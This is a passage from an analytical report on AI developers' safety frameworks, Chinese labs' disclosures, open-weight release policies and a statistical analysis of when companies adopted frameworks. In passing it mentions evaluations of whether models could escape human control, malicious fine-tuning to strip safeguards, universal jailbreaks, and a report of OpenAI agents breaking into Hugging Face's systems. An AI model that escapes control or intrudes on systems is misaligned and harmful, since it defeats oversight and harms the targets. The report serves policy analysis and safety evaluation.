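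The government's own AI Safety Governance Framework covers severe risks more directly. A national standards committee issued the first version in 2024 and the third in September 2026. According to Thorbecke, version 3.0 explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the second version as a technical document that refined the risk categories and explored ways of grading them. Companies can learn from these texts which risks concern the government, but the texts are guidance, and a developer can follow them without publishing anything.

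China may introduce binding rules. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark targets problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are very different from the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon.

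It is less clear who in the Chinese state would test for severe risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear set up to test frontier models.

In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two models from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that it anonymises most results. The companies and the state may therefore know which models did badly, but people choosing a model to download do not.

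### Counting published safety results

The best measure of how much these companies disclose comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis checked each of 857 models for a published safety evaluation result that it could match to that specific model. Nine of the ten companies (all except 01.AI) had released these models between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

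It found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of these had them at or before launch, so people could use the other 22 before they could read the results. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some statement about safety but no model-specific results.

The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. They averaged about 95 releases each, so most of the 857 can't have been flagship models. Many must have been smaller or specialised versions, on which a full set of weapons and hacking tests would waste money. The count also goes back to 2021, before any company had a framework. A better measure would be the share of each company's strongest models that had results at launch. Still, only nine releases in nearly six years had results at launch, an average of one per company, which is few even if all nine were flagships.

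### Not publishing and not testing

SemiAnalysis counted publications and noted that companies could have tested privately. A company that tests privately may still catch a dangerous model, although outsiders cannot check its results. If a company does not test at all, nobody finds out that a model is dangerous until the model is in use.

Some Chinese developers test their models but publish little about it. The filing rules require them to test, at least for content. Zhipu also has internal safety policies, which it described to the Future of Life Institute. Alibaba has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and a separate security team, and the institute found it more open than its peers about how its models tend to misbehave.

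DeepSeek's safety testing is harder to assess. The company released R1 in January 2025 and published safety results for it in a journal article that September, so it either tested the model late or held the results back for some months. When DeepSeek released V3.2, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* could not establish whether the company had tested the model for safety. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that companies should still run the tests, because they need to know whether a model is dangerous before they release its weights.

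Outsiders have filled some of the gap. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models. The researchers found that the basic building blocks of a loss of human control were already present and measurable. Such tests give the public some information about the models, but they come after release and don't commit the developers to anything.

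This private and outside testing does not change the record of which developers adopted frameworks, but it shows that the lack of a framework does not mean that no safety work was done.

### The disclosures of late 2026

Between August and November 2026, four Chinese developers did things that would have been surprising a year earlier.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had found vulnerabilities in software including the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet) and widely used VMware and Apache products. Zhipu initially held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, then released them in stages after security reviews. It also offered to let open-source maintainers use a GLM model to scan their code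 for bugs.

A delay like this gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. The benefit is temporary, and Zhipu acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The company had also published no rule on which abilities justify a delay or how long one should last, so it is unclear whether its next model will also be delayed.

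In October, Moonshot instead announced that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company planned to release the weights by 4 November, eleven days after the announcement. If the model really lacks the ability, the protection should last longer than a trained refusal, which people with the weights may be able to remove. But someone could still train the ability back in, and a company can say it reduced an ability without saying how much is left.

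Tencent did something similar with Hy4, which it launched on 4 November. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company limited the cybersecurity material in the training data to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Tencent also published an 81-page system card that included independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke writes that no major Chinese AI company had done this before.

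The system card is the fullest of these disclosures, but it covers one model and is not a framework. At the launch, Tencent (2026) promised the weights and the card "in the coming days", so by SemiAnalysis's strict measure the results came after launch, though people could not yet download the model at that point.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro, and the report came out on 26 November. According to a Bloomberg column, the question was whether the system could escape human control. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms. Some frontier developers elsewhere keep the right to redact what their evaluators publish.

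But the assessment probably came late. DeepSeek usually puts a model's release date in its name, and if "0813" means 13 August, people had been using this version for 15 weeks when the report came out. An assessment this late can't stop the release of the model it covers, though it can inform the next one. DeepSeek is also under no obligation to commission another.

Alibaba and ByteDance also made smaller changes. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department.

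This is real progress, made without frameworks. Three of the four main steps were about hacking, where the danger had become concrete that summer. They were also decisions about single models. A framework would set a public rule for when a company will delay a model, and all ten companies still lack such a rule.

### Deference to the state

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute think Chinese developers leave severe risks to the government. They told Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive deference to regulation", and said that a strategy for highly advanced AI that relies entirely on official guidance is "complete passivity".

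Zhipu's survey answers fit this well. If a model exceeds the unacceptable level, Zhipu plans to notify a regulator, whereas American companies typically state in their frameworks what they themselves will do. If executives expect officials to make the decision, they may think it pointless, or even presumptuous, to publish a document explaining how the company would decide.

This explanation has two problems. Chinese regulation mostly covers content, so it has given companies little to defer to on weapons and hacking. A company that defers to the state could also publish that as its policy, including the threshold at which it would call the regulator. Zhipu has apparently written such a policy but kept it private.

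Chinese developers may have acted on their own judgement in late 2026, or they may have been guessing what officials would soon want. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 in August, before the government's new framework appeared in September, so it wasn't waiting for that text. But Beijing's concern was already visible. In July, President Xi Jinping attended the country's main AI conference for the first time, and the conference brought safety announcements. In September, AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that the hacking ability of top models was leading Beijing to see the dangers differently. If the companies were anticipating what officials wanted, that would explain why several of them moved within four months of each other.

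### The political risk of naming a danger

A company that publishes a threshold admits that its future models might cause terrible harm, which could be awkward in China. Thorbecke notes that officials have publicly dismissed existential threats from AI as American fearmongering, even though the government cares a great deal about control. A company that published a plan for handling a loss of control of its AI might seem to side with the Americans or attract inspectors, and foreign critics might quote the plan against it.

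The evidence for this is indirect. CAICT anonymises bad results, which suggests that someone wants to avoid embarrassing particular companies, but it may do so only to get them to take part. No company has said that it kept a framework private for political reasons, though one that had would be unlikely to admit it.

The evidence against this explanation is stronger. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which depends on the state, published red lines for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, with no visible penalty. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said publicly that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe. The newsletter Inferential Gap considers it obvious that American AI leaders have influenced Tang's thinking about safety. The explanation is also weaker than it would have been in 2024 because the government's own framework now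 includes loss of control, but it may still account for some of the early silence.

### Thin safety staff and scarce chips

Chinese developers may also lack the people and computing power for the work. ByteDance is one of the largest technology companies in the world, yet its safety department made news in October 2026, which suggests it had not had such a department before, though it may have had safety staff elsewhere.

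The shortage of computing power is a more specific problem. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* defines compute scarcity in China as limited access to leading chips for training, running models and safety evaluation. Serious tests of a model's hacking ability can involve hundreds of long attempts, and a company short of chips has to run them on chips it would otherwise use for training or for serving paying customers.

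This could explain why some companies test so little, but it is a much less convincing reason for having no document, since the Shanghai text was free to copy. Money is also less of an obstacle than it was. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion. DeepSeek has also shown that it can hire outside testers, much as G42 got help with its framework from METR and SaferAI.

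### Distance from the frontier

A developer whose models trail the most advanced ones can argue that any new danger will appear in those models first. This was a reasonable position for most Chinese companies in 2024. The Seoul pledge is partly consistent with it, because the pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

By late 2026, the size of the gap between Chinese models and the leading closed models depended on the measure. On Zhipu's own coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of tasks, more than Claude Opus 4.8 (29.5%) but less than Claude Fable 5 (39.5%). On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, it scored 42.3%, behind older Grok and Claude Opus models. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are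 under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and linked it to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

The gap between Chinese models and the frontier fits the timing of the recent changes better than any other explanation. Chinese companies disclosed little while their models were clearly weaker, and began delaying and restricting them when the models became good at hacking. Analysts had partly expected this. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings that regulation might soon change as GLM-5.2, the previous model, approached the frontier.

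Being behind the leading models is a poor excuse for having no framework, because a framework is meant to be ready before the dangerous model is. OpenAI released Astra, which had found and used previously unknown software flaws during testing, in early September 2026. A Chinese model three months behind it would have the same abilities in December 2026, and one nine months behind would have them in June 2027. Many of these companies release their models' weights, which can't be undone, so they would have to decide what to do before then.

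## Open-weight release as a reason for late or missing frameworks

Many of the capable developers without a framework, including Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu, release the weights of important models. The first three companies to publish a framework kept the weights of their best models private. This may be because a standard framework assumes the developer still controls a model after releasing it.

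### What a developer gives up with the weights

A company that runs its model as a service can keep improving its safeguards after release, or withdraw the model if they fail. If it releases the weights instead, it loses these options. Classifiers on its servers don't protect copies running elsewhere. The model's trained refusals come with the download, but users can remove them by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that removing them takes little money or effort, and that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by accident. A licence can forbid misuse, but it is hard to enforce against someone the developer can't identify.

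The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people ask a downloaded copy to do, so it may learn about an attack only from the news. It also can't recall the copies. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to protect model weights from theft, but this protection no longer matters once anyone can download them.

Frameworks typically let a company deploy a model above a threshold once safeguards have reduced the risk. If no safeguard works reliably after people download the weights, setting a threshold amounts to promising not to release the weights of any model above it. A company that sells access to a closed model has to pay for safeguards when it reaches its threshold, and may lose a few customers. An open-weight developer has to cancel the release or start selling access, though it may have attracted its users and investors by promising open weights.

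This promise barely restricts a company whose models are far from any threshold. If open weights do discourage frameworks, companies catching up with the frontier should be the most reluctant to publish one, because they may soon have to keep the promise.

### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

Meta is the best counter-example, because it published its framework in February 2025 while it was still releasing the weights of its leading Llama models. Meta wrote in it that it had been open-sourcing AI research and models for over a decade.

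Meta started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent, identified scenarios that could lead to them, and asked how much a model would contribute to each one. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, Meta rated it critical and promised to stop developing it. If a model would help significantly but not enable the scenario, Meta rated it high and would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta could release the weights of models rated moderate.

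The word "uniquely" gives an open-weight developer considerable leeway. Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if people can already download a rival's model that enables the same one. This test is sensible for a single release, since withholding Meta's model would achieve little. But five companies could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and by this measure none would have added much risk.

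Meta also gave outsiders little way to check how it applied its framework. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment against the framework for the Llama 4 models, which Meta released in April 2025. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

### The 2026 version

On 8 April 2026 Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which applies to both open and closed models. It adds loss of control to the risks covered and commits Meta to publishing a report with each frontier release and updating it if Meta later opens a closed model. It also weakens an important rule by allowing Meta to continue developing a critical model if the company judges the catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels".

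The new version deals with open weights much more directly. Before an open release, Meta must consider attackers who retrain the model, and must itself train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. For hacking, Meta starts with simple exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and has to run harder tests before deploying it. A model with only a 13% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach that level:

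1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

Meta names Cybench as a possible source of these exercises. Mistral Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, so under Meta's rules it would very likely have needed the harder tests.

The rules for biology fit open weights less well. In Meta's example, a model above the moderate level must refuse, or answer safely, at least 80% of a set of questions that could support work on biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% under attacks designed to get around its refusals. These thresholds might be useful for a chatbot Meta runs itself, but they offer little reassurance about weights that someone can retrain to answer everything. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards to withstand realistic attackers, including people who retrain the model. If Meta applied that requirement strictly, it could release almost no high-risk model openly.

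### How Meta's release policy changed

Meta announced the new framework on the same day as its first closed model in the Muse series. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the release a clean break from Llama, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow.

| Date | Model | Place in Meta's range | Weights |
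|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Most advanced series | Released |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Leading model | Kept private |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Small model trained from Muse Spark | Released |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Leading model | Kept private |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Below Muse Wonder | Released |

In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open-source AI. At the time, Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, described as its most advanced model on the market. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, available through an API, three days before the Muse Spark weights came out. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who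 leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

Meta applied its framework to the open release. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the 816-billion-parameter model met the thresholds for release and had received extra safety training. Users can undo that kind of training, and on the same day PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for retraining the model. Meta's announcement does not mention testing a deliberately retrained version, though the company put detailed results in a separate model card. People could already download the weights when Meta promised the full evaluation report "soon". Meta should have published the report first, because nobody can reverse an open-weight release.

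Meta has therefore had a framework under both policies, but its example is weaker evidence than it was in 2025 because its most capable model is now closed. If that model crosses a threshold, Meta can add safeguards and keep selling it.

### OpenAI's deliberately harmful versions

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before the release, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

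For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve security exercises in which it could write and run code. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, so it could gain skill as well as lose its refusals. They then compared the retrained versions with other open and closed models.

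The retrained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both subjects. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but the researchers did not think it advanced the frontier much. OpenAI released it partly because of these results.

This test is close to what a framework for open weights should require. It assumes that the safeguards will fail and measures the remaining risk. It also simulates a well-equipped attacker, since few criminals have OpenAI's experience of training models. But the result covers only the attacks available in August 2025, and the weights will still be in circulation when training methods and tools have improved. A cautious developer would therefore want the model to be well below the threshold.

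If gpt-oss had failed OpenAI's own safety test, the company could have kept the model private and lost only some goodwill among developers, because it earned its money from closed models. The same result could threaten the whole business of a company that has only open models.

### Amazon and Thinking Machines

Amazon published its framework in February 2025 and released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the model's size as 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat every other American open-weight model on all seven coding benchmarks it published. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, compared with 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 55.3 for the older GPT-5.5.

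Amazon had a framework and still gave away Ergo, a strong model. No public assessment of Ergo under the framework had appeared by 5 December, so it is unclear how much the framework affected the decision. Amazon also has less to lose than a specialist AI company, because it rents out computers. It optimised Ergo for its own chips, so even a free model can bring in customers. If Amazon had to keep a later model closed, it could sell access instead.

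Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, depends more on open models because it sells tools for customising them. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company decides whether to release weights. The company tests the model, including with its guardrails removed, and assesses whether defenders are ready for it. It can widen access in stages, starting with a service it monitors, and plans to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage.

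Before releasing its Inkling models, the company gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the models to study the worst harm they could do. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. This is the same kind of comparison as Meta's "uniquely" criterion, and it has the same weakness when many companies use it in turn.

The document arguably meets the broad definition of a framework but seems to fall short of the strict one, because it relies on judgement at each stage instead of a fixed threshold. Thinking Machines hadn't signed the Seoul pledge and says its models aren't the most capable at the frontier, so the document probably doesn't change the count for either set of developers. But it is good evidence that a company built around open weights can write a public policy for releasing them.

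### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the model's debut prompted American companies to campaign against restrictions on open weights. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models.

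The companies' letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix more flaws in a model they can inspect.

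Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although they mostly sell closed models. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. They include Mistral and eight of the twelve companies with frameworks, counting xAI through its parent company, SpaceX. Companies can evidently support open weights and still publish a framework, at least if they also have other products to sell.

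The letter does conflict with frameworks in one passage, where the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Frameworks are meant to work before any harm occurs, and a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after the first harm has been demonstrated.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depended on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He said a ban on American businesses using open models would do nothing to stop criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable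 models, open or closed.

Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly because he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions.

Equal testing would affect closed and open-weight developers differently. A closed developer whose model fails can add safeguards and sell it, whereas an open-weight developer may have to abandon the release. Anthropic would gain commercially, which is a good reason to examine its argument carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had used reasoning similar to its opponents' in June, when it objected to a US order restricting its own models, arguing that the same capability was widely available elsewhere.

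### Do frameworks suit only closed sellers?

Developers of open models can reasonably complain that companies with closed models wrote the first frameworks, and that several standard elements describe things only those companies can do. An open-weight developer that copied the format would have to leave parts blank or make promises it couldn't keep. A grader would then mark it down for its business model, even if its models were weaker and less dangerous than those of a higher-scoring company.

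Frameworks also tend to cover the dangers of releasing weights but not those of keeping them private. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes Zuckerberg's August essay, which called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". If a few companies control the most powerful AI, they may abuse that power or all fail in the same way, and capability thresholds for hacking or pathogens don't measure either risk.

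Open models can also be useful in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The safeguards on closed models also fail. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects.

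These are good arguments for a different kind of framework, but they don't justify having none. Suppose tests before release miss a dangerous ability. A closed-model developer that discovers the mistake a month later can fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, so the public faces a month of risk. An open-weight developer can't do either, so it has more reason to test thoroughly before release and to decide in advance which results would stop it from releasing the model.

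Most of what an open-weight developer needs to publish in a framework doesn't depend on running a service. The developer can set thresholds, test retrained versions of its models, name the person who approves a release and give outsiders time to object. It can also try to remove dangerous knowledge during training, as Tencent and Moonshot have tried to do for hacking. If that works reliably, crossing a threshold would no longer amount to a ban on release, because further work might make the model safe to release.

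The same article reports recent SaferAI tests that give a reason not to rely on refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that the testers couldn't finish the benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that defenders may not keep up if models with such abilities are free to download, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

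### Cause or coincidence

Open weights and missing frameworks could go together because both can result from being behind the frontier, even if one doesn't cause the other. Such a company may struggle to charge for its model, so it gives the weights away to win users. It may also think a framework is unnecessary because stronger models already exist.

Meta's history partly supports each account. Nolan suggests that its return to open weights in August may have been an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of its rivals'. But in April it had kept Muse Spark closed, even though SemiAnalysis judged that the model lagged two Chinese open models on most benchmarks. Meta published its first framework while its best models were open, which counts against the idea that open weights keep companies from adopting frameworks. It published the more demanding version on the day it launched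 a closed model, which fits that idea.

Comparing open-weight and closed companies at the same distance from the frontier would give better evidence. If closed companies six months behind the frontier publish frameworks sooner than open-weight companies equally far behind, distance from the frontier can't be the whole explanation. The comparison has to use each company's position and release policy before it decided on a framework, because both can change afterwards. It should also account for home country, because many open-weight developers are Chinese.

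Companies that change their release policy would also provide useful evidence. If a developer without a framework stopped releasing the weights of its best models and soon published a framework, with no change in its ranking or in the law, open-weight release would look like the obstacle. Internal records showing that executives rejected a draft because a threshold might block a planned release could be even more revealing.

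The two explanations also imply opposite behavior from an open-weight developer that catches up. If it had no framework because it was behind, it should publish one as it reaches the frontier. It should instead become more reluctant if the reason was open weights, because a framework's thresholds would begin to block actual releases. Moonshot may be the first test, since its Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026.

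## What the publication dates show when counted

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for measuring how long an event takes to happen when it has not yet happened to some of the subjects. The name comes from medicine, where researchers use these methods to study how long patients live after treatment. When the methods are applied to frameworks, a developer "survives" for as long as it has not published one.

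### The hazard and the survival curve

For any period, let n be the number of companies in the risk set at the start and d the number that publish a first framework during it. The hazard is

h = d / n.

The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of companies still without a framework at time t. The usual way to estimate it comes from the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, who in 1958 proposed multiplying together the shares that get through each period without the event:

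S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ),

where k is the last period up to time t. If someone watches every company to the end, this is the same as counting how many are left. The formula becomes useful when a company drops out early, because the company then counts in n while it is under observation and not afterwards.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before the Seoul pledge, so seventeen of the twenty signatories start on 21 May 2024 with S at 17/17. Naver published in June, which takes the curve to 16/17, or 94%. Magic followed in July, leaving 15/17, or 88%. Seven more companies published around the February 2025 deadline:

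S = 16/17 × 15/16 × 8/15 = 8/17 ≈ 47%.

The eight signatories without a framework include IBM and Samsung, whose documents don't count as frameworks. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also counted eight signatories without one.

No other signatory is known to have published a first framework since then. xAI's final version of August 2025 replaced a draft that already counts, and Naver's withdrawal in July 2026 doesn't undo its adoption. Inflection does change the figure, though. It stopped competing to build new models in November 2024, so it was no longer in the risk set when the deadline arrived. That leaves fourteen companies in February 2025, and half of them published:

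S = 15/17 × 7/14 ≈ 44%.

This assumes that Inflection would have been as likely to publish as the others if it had carried on, which is doubtful because a company that has just lost most of its staff is unlikely to write a safety framework. But the difference between 44% and 47% is too small to matter.

### How much the coding matters

The table repeats the calculation under other coding rules. Every row after the first removes Inflection in November 2024.

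| Coding | Still without a framework, end of March 2025 | At the last check |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection stays in the risk set | 47% | 47% |
| Inflection leaves | 44% | 44% |
| xAI's draft does not count | 50% | 44% |
| IBM's and Samsung's documents count | 32% | 32% |
| Later signatories enter on 7 February 2025 | 44% | 44% |
| Strict definition of a framework | 69% | 63% |

The late-entry row takes the most work. Of the first sixteen signatories, thirteen had no framework when they signed. Naver's publication left twelve, and Inflection's exit left eleven. Meta and G42 then published, leaving nine, before NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February and raised the risk set to twelve. Five of those twelve published within weeks:

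S = 12/13 × 9/11 × 7/12 ≈ 44%.

Magic drops out of this version altogether, because it published about seven months before it signed. The result matches the earlier 44% by coincidence.

The share of developers without a framework depends much more on how a framework is defined than on the date of entry. Under the strict definition, which requires a threshold and a condition for halting, nearly two thirds of the seventeen developers still have no framework, and Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA never adopted one. Counting the IBM and Samsung documents lowers that share to less than a third.

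The median waiting time is especially sensitive to whether xAI's draft is counted, which can move it by five months. With the draft, the survival curve falls below 50% when NVIDIA publishes, about ten months after Seoul at the latest. Without it, the curve is still at 50.4% in March 2025 and falls below 50% only when xAI publishes its final version in August, fifteen months after Seoul.

The standard margin of error around the 44% estimate, calculated with Greenwood's formula, runs from about 20% to 68%. This range is hard to interpret because the signatories are not a sample from a larger group, but it gives a rough idea of how different the curve could have looked if a few executives had decided otherwise.

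### Almost nothing except at the deadline

| Period | Risk set at the start | First frameworks | Hazard over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 to January 2025 | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| February and March 2025 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0% |

These periods differ in length, so adoption is easier to compare by company-month, meaning one company observed for one month. Before February 2025, two adoptions occurred in about 126 company-months, a hazard of 1.6% a month. In February alone, at least six of the fourteen companies (43%) published.

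If publication had been equally likely in every company-month, the probability of at least seven of the nine adoptions falling in the two months around the summit would be below one in a million. This calculation treats the companies as independent, which they weren't, because they could read and copy one another's documents. Even so, chance does not plausibly explain the clustering.

The zero in the last row doesn't show whether the seven remaining companies have refused for good or are merely slow. Records for five of them stop with METR's list of December 2025, and only those for Mistral and Zhipu reach June 2026. Together, the seven contribute about 68 company-months without an adoption. If each company had a 4.3% chance of publishing each month, we would still see no adoptions over that many company-months about one time in twenty, yet each company would have roughly a 40% chance of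 publishing within a year.

### DeepSeek publishes in December 2026

DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul pledge, was slow to publish a policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reported that the company put one on its website on 3 December 2026, which reduces the number of leading Chinese developers without a known framework from ten to nine.

The policy sorts unreleased models into three tiers. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest available open-weight model in the relevant area of risk, and DeepSeek may release its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. It needs further analysis, added protections and the approval of a new ethics committee with at least seven members. An L3 model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may release its weights only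 if a written assessment finds enough of a margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines. If the assessment finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek does not release the model.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns tiers separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model could be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for chemical and biological risks. Before openly releasing a model, DeepSeek must also test the model without the safeguards used on DeepSeek's own service.

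This meets the broad definition of a framework and, on these descriptions, the strict one too, because it has thresholds and a condition for withholding a model. One weakness is that the tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a reckless open release by a competitor could move DeepSeek's next model from L2 to L1 without making it any less dangerous. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has the same problem. DeepSeek's red lines may limit the damage, but an L1 model doesn't get the extra analysis of those lines that an L2 model does.

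DeepSeek's adoption date, 3 December 2026, doesn't affect the signatories' curve, but it greatly changes any comparison between signatories and non-signatories.

### Signatories against seven companies that never signed

China Economic Review reported a SemiAnalysis count that covers the seven leading Chinese developers that never signed, including DeepSeek. By 2 December 2026, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, and none of these seven was known to have published one.

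Fisher's exact test measures how surprising such a gap would be if signing and publishing were unrelated. It takes the 27 companies and the twelve adopters as given, and asks how often a random group of seven would contain no adopters. There are 888,030 ways to choose seven companies from 27, and 6,435 of them contain no adopters. The two-sided version adds any result in the other direction that is at least as unlikely, which here means the 792 groups made up entirely of adopters:

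p = (6,435 + 792) / 888,030 ≈ 0.008.

DeepSeek's publication raises the p-value to 0.077, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Before that, the p-value was below the cutoff, which looked like strong evidence of an association.

| Comparison | Signatories with a framework | Others with a framework | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DeepSeek published | 12 of 20 | 0 of 7 | 0.008 |
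| After DeepSeek published | 12 of 20 | 1 of 7 | 0.077 |
| Without signatories that published before signing | 8 of 16 | 1 of 7 | 0.18 |
| With Thinking Machines added to the others | 12 of 20 | 2 of 8 | 0.21 |

Signatories are still about four times as likely to have a framework, so the change in the result between 2 and 3 December does not mean that signing suddenly stopped mattering. The result was never solid, because a single document could change it this much.

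The last two rows deal with choices that made the pledge look more effective. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had all published before they signed, so signing can't have caused their frameworks. Magic is the worst case, since the simple comparison credits the pledge with a policy that Magic wrote as a non-signatory. The list of seven non-signatories was chosen for convenience and is incomplete. It omits Thinking Machines, for example, whose document on open weights arguably counts as a framework.

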